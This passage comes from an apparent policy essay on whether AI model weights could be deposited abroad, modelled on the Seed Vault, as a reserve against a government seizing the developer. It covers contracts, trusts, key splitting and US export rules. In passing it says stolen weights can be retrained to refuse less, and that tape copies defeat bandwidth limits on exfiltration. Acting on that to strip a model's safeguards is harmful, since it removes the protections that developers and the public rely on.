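If Norway required a licence to export model weights, it could refuse one to a developer it believed to be under orders, but it could also refuse one to a lawful successor. Customs inspections are also a greater risk for weights than for seeds, because an official could copy the entire model from an unencrypted tape.

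The enforcement rules favour a host that wants to resist. Only a Norwegian court can enforce an arbitration award against the ministry, so a captured developer would have to win the arbitration and then persuade a judge in Norway to enforce the award. In practice the ministry could delay for a long time. But a depositor can't rely on a host to break its own contract, and a host willing to ignore an illegitimate request might also ignore a legitimate one.

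### Separating withdrawal from deletion

Some of this problem is specific to seed. The ministry can't return a box of seed and also keep it, as a host could with model weights, so depositors with a right to withdraw their seed could together empty the vault.

A contract for weights could let the developer request copies at any time but not order deletion on its own. A government that took control of the developer and made it send a notice would then gain nothing it didn't already have. The contract should also rule out other ways of emptying the reserve, such as letting the agreement expire or amending it by mutual consent, both of which the seed contract allows.

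An honest developer couldn't recall a model either, even if it discovered that the model was far more dangerous than it had thought, or a court ordered it to delete the model because it was trained on data the developer had no right to use. Haggstrom's objection to keeping weights after an emergency shutdown is stronger if the developer has given up the power to destroy them.

One compromise would be to require a second approval for deletion, from people who live outside the developer's country and have no business interests there. A waiting period alone would give less protection, because a government that expects to rule for decades can easily wait a year. The delay would help only if somebody abroad used it to go to court. ICARDA had a protection similar to the second approval by accident, because the people with authority over its seed were beyond the reach of the fighters at its headquarters.

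### Who should be the depositor

The table compares four possible depositors under a contract like the Seed Vault's.

| Depositor | Threats it could resist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Accidents, war damage | Orders from its home government, bankruptcy |
| A state | Failure of the developer, loss of territory | A ruler who captures the state itself |
| An international body | Orders from any single government | Pressure from its largest members or donors |
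| A trust set up beforehand | Later orders to the developer | Pressure on trustees, disputes over when to release |

The developer is the simplest choice of depositor because it already has the files, the software and the staff. However, an entrenched government could command the developer more easily than any other depositor. Using a foreign subsidiary would help only a little, since the parent company can usually replace the subsidiary's directors.

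A state might deposit copies of the models that its courts, hospitals or tax offices depend on, if it can obtain the weights. The deposit would protect it against a supplier's bankruptcy, and perhaps against an invasion, if its government survived in exile. It would offer almost no protection from a domestic takeover, because whoever controls the government can normally act for the state.

When two groups claim to speak for a state that has deposited weights abroad, the host government's foreign policy at the time may decide which group can reclaim them. Two rival boards of Venezuela's central bank, one appointed by Nicolás Maduro and the other by Juan Guaidó, claimed the country's gold at the Bank of England. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts had to accept their own government's recognition of Guaidó as president. Maduro's officials controlled the bank's offices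 in Caracas, but that did not settle who could give orders about the gold.

An international body would most resemble ICARDA, whose host country could occupy its land but had no right to direct its management. Governments often grant such bodies legal immunities, which can protect their offices and archives from searches. But the Plant Treaty gave ICARDA a recognised purpose and gave other countries a reason to help it. No comparable treaty exists for model weights, and negotiating one could take years. The body would also need weights to deposit, and the countries where the leading developers work might not allow the weights to leave.

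A trust seems the best fit for the captured-depositor problem. While the developer is still free to act, it would give a copy to trustees in other countries under a deed it can't revoke. The trustees would become the depositor, so a later letter from the developer would have no legal effect on the host. Software companies already use a simpler arrangement called escrow, in which a third party holds a program's source code and releases it to customers if the supplier fails.

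Escrow works because outsiders can verify a bankruptcy from a court record. The point at which a government becomes illegitimate is much harder to define. If the deed requires a ruling by a domestic court, an entrenched government can prevent one by appointing the judges. If it leaves the decision to the trustees, five private individuals might decide which side in a civil conflict gets a powerful AI model. A rule based on recognition by several named governments is easier to apply, but it lets those governments choose who gets the model.

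A government could bribe the trustees, charge them with crimes or threaten their relatives. The developer's shareholders might sue its directors for giving away control of a valuable asset, and its creditors might try to recover the weights after a bankruptcy. The developer would also need to license the trustees to run the model, because holding the files wouldn't by itself give them the legal right to use them.

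### Who should be the host

A private host may be cheap and competent, but its owner can sell it. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the model-publishing website Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promised to keep the site open, according to The Next Web, but a developer that had chosen Hugging Face for its independence from the large chip makers would still end up with a host owned by one. A contract for weights could let the depositor move its copy before such a sale takes effect, although this right would help little if the depositor were captured at the same time.

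A state is harder to buy, and it can give the store police protection and a legal basis. It also has more reason to misuse what it holds. Norway gains nothing by opening boxes of seed that anyone can request, but a host with access to a closed model could study it or run it for its own security services. Encryption would prevent that only while the host lacked the key.

The host also needs access to hardware. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, introduced a rule that covers advanced chips even after they have left the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule applies to anyone who possesses the chips, including a data centre operator that did not import them. The firm doubts that existing law clearly authorises the whole rule.

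The new control applies when a data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, other countries under an American arms embargo, or Macau. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Restoring one copy of Mistral Large 4 would take no more than 24 of them, so a modest restoration for another client would be unaffected. The rule matters more as a sign that a stronger state such as the United States could block a restoration it opposed by restricting the chips, without touching the stored files.

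The choice of country therefore affects whether anyone could run the model there. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. A host in one of those countries could easily store tapes but might struggle to equip a data centre. Storing the weights in one country and arranging computing power in another would avoid this problem but would require a second government's consent.

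### Secrecy against duplication

Closed weights would not meet the Seed Vault's requirement that deposits be available to others. Clause 4.3 also lets the ministry give available seed the highest priority. Availability makes the seed safe to store too, because people can get it free from a genebank and have no need to steal it.

Closed weights are worth stealing, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) describes 38 ways to attack a developer's systems and obtain them. The report sets out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the best-funded operations of the most capable states. One of its first recommendations is to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. An offsite reserve goes against that advice, even if it adds only one copy.

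According to the report, developers would probably need help from their own government's security agencies to reach the highest level. Relying on that help is reasonable against most threats, but a reserve meant to protect against domestic seizure would have to do without it, or accept that the government knows where the copy is and how it is guarded.

The size of the files also helps protect them. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte per second, copying out a 2.1 TB model would take about 24 days, which gives staff time to notice. A tape removes this protection, because one cartridge holds the whole model and fits in a coat pocket. Guards at an offsite store would therefore have to control people and objects at least as strictly as a developer controls its network.

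A thief can't read an encrypted tape without the key, so who holds the key matters more than who holds the tape. If only the developer has the key, the reserve fails when the developer is captured, but a host that has the key can use the model. An owner can split the key so that, for example, any three of five holders can decrypt the weights together but two cannot. Somebody still has to decrypt the files before running them, and the restored model then needs the same protection as the original.

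A reserve of a widely copied open-weight model avoids these problems because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

### Export rules on weights

Sending weights to a foreign host is an export, and the American rules on such exports changed several times in less than two years. In January 2025, under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain closed models. The threshold was more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. The control could also apply to weights produced abroad with chips based on American technology.

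Faegre Drinker (2025) describes exceptions to the control for low-risk destinations if the recipient took certain security measures, so a well-guarded deposit in an allied country might have qualified. It also describes rules for storing advanced models in riskier places. The control did not cover open-weight models.

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the auditing office of the US Congress, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect and that the Commerce Department should have submitted the announcement to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned that companies relying on the announcement still faced some risk, since the government has five years to bring a case.

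The rule of 19 November 2026 finally removed the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it rescinds most of the January 2025 rule, including the category for model weights. Holland & Knight confirms that it also rescinds the provision on weights produced abroad. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the final version may differ. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses chips and does not mention weights.

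As of December 2026, the January 2025 licence requirement no longer prevents an American developer from sending closed weights abroad. Sanctions and other export rules still apply and could make a deposit unlawful, and the June directive shows that the department can restrict a particular model overnight. The November rule also lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence for specified items.

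The First Amendment might limit a US licensing rule for model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. If American courts decided that they do, the government would probably have to justify the rule more carefully. A developer could hardly rely on that argument in an emergency, because a court might take months to rule.

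A developer would have to deposit its weights early, as ICARDA did when it shipped seeds in peacetime. If the developer waits until it fears its own government, that government will probably have already forbidden the export.

### The case for and against a reserve

Supporters could argue that a reserve would let a lawful successor start from a version of the model that the old ruler's people had not altered. It might also discourage seizure, since a ruler could no longer be sure of a monopoly. This deterrent is speculative, because someone seizing power might care far more about controlling the model now than about who could run it later.

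One objection is that the reserve spreads a dangerous capability. A developer that sells access to a model can monitor its users, block requests and suspend accounts. A thief with the weights faces none of these controls and can retrain the model to refuse less. In June 2026 the American government treated a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards as a matter of national security, and on that view a stolen copy of the weights would be considerably worse.

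A host could also release model weights to the wrong claimant. An exiled general might persuade a sympathetic host that he represents the lawful government. A deposed dictator might make the same claim, supported by old company documents, and use the weights to try to regain power. The host could even back a weak claimant to gain influence over the country. Seeds pose much less of this danger because they can't be used for surveillance or cyberattacks.

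Much of the disagreement depends on how likely the reserve is to reach the right people. Let q be the chance that a government seizes every domestic copy, r the chance that the reserve then reaches a lawful successor, and t the added chance of theft. If B is the benefit of a successful recovery and H the harm from a theft, the reserve does more good than harm when:

q × r × B > t × H

If q is 1%, r is 20% and t is 2%, the left side is 0.002 × B and the right side is 0.02 × H, so the benefit would have to be more than ten times the harm. If a better contract and an independent trust raised r to 80%, that threshold would fall to 2.5 times. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out both deterrence and misuse by a rival claimant. Still, it shows why a reserve under the Seed Vault's ordinary withdrawal rule is hard to defend for this purpose, because a captured developer could bring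 r close to zero while the risk of theft would remain for as long as the copy existed.

The developer could reduce the harm by depositing only older models. A model several years behind the best would be less dangerous if stolen and might still run a tax office or help a court search its files, but it would be less useful against a ruler with the newest systems. Once open-weight models had overtaken it, a thief would gain little by stealing it, but a successor could download something better instead of using it.
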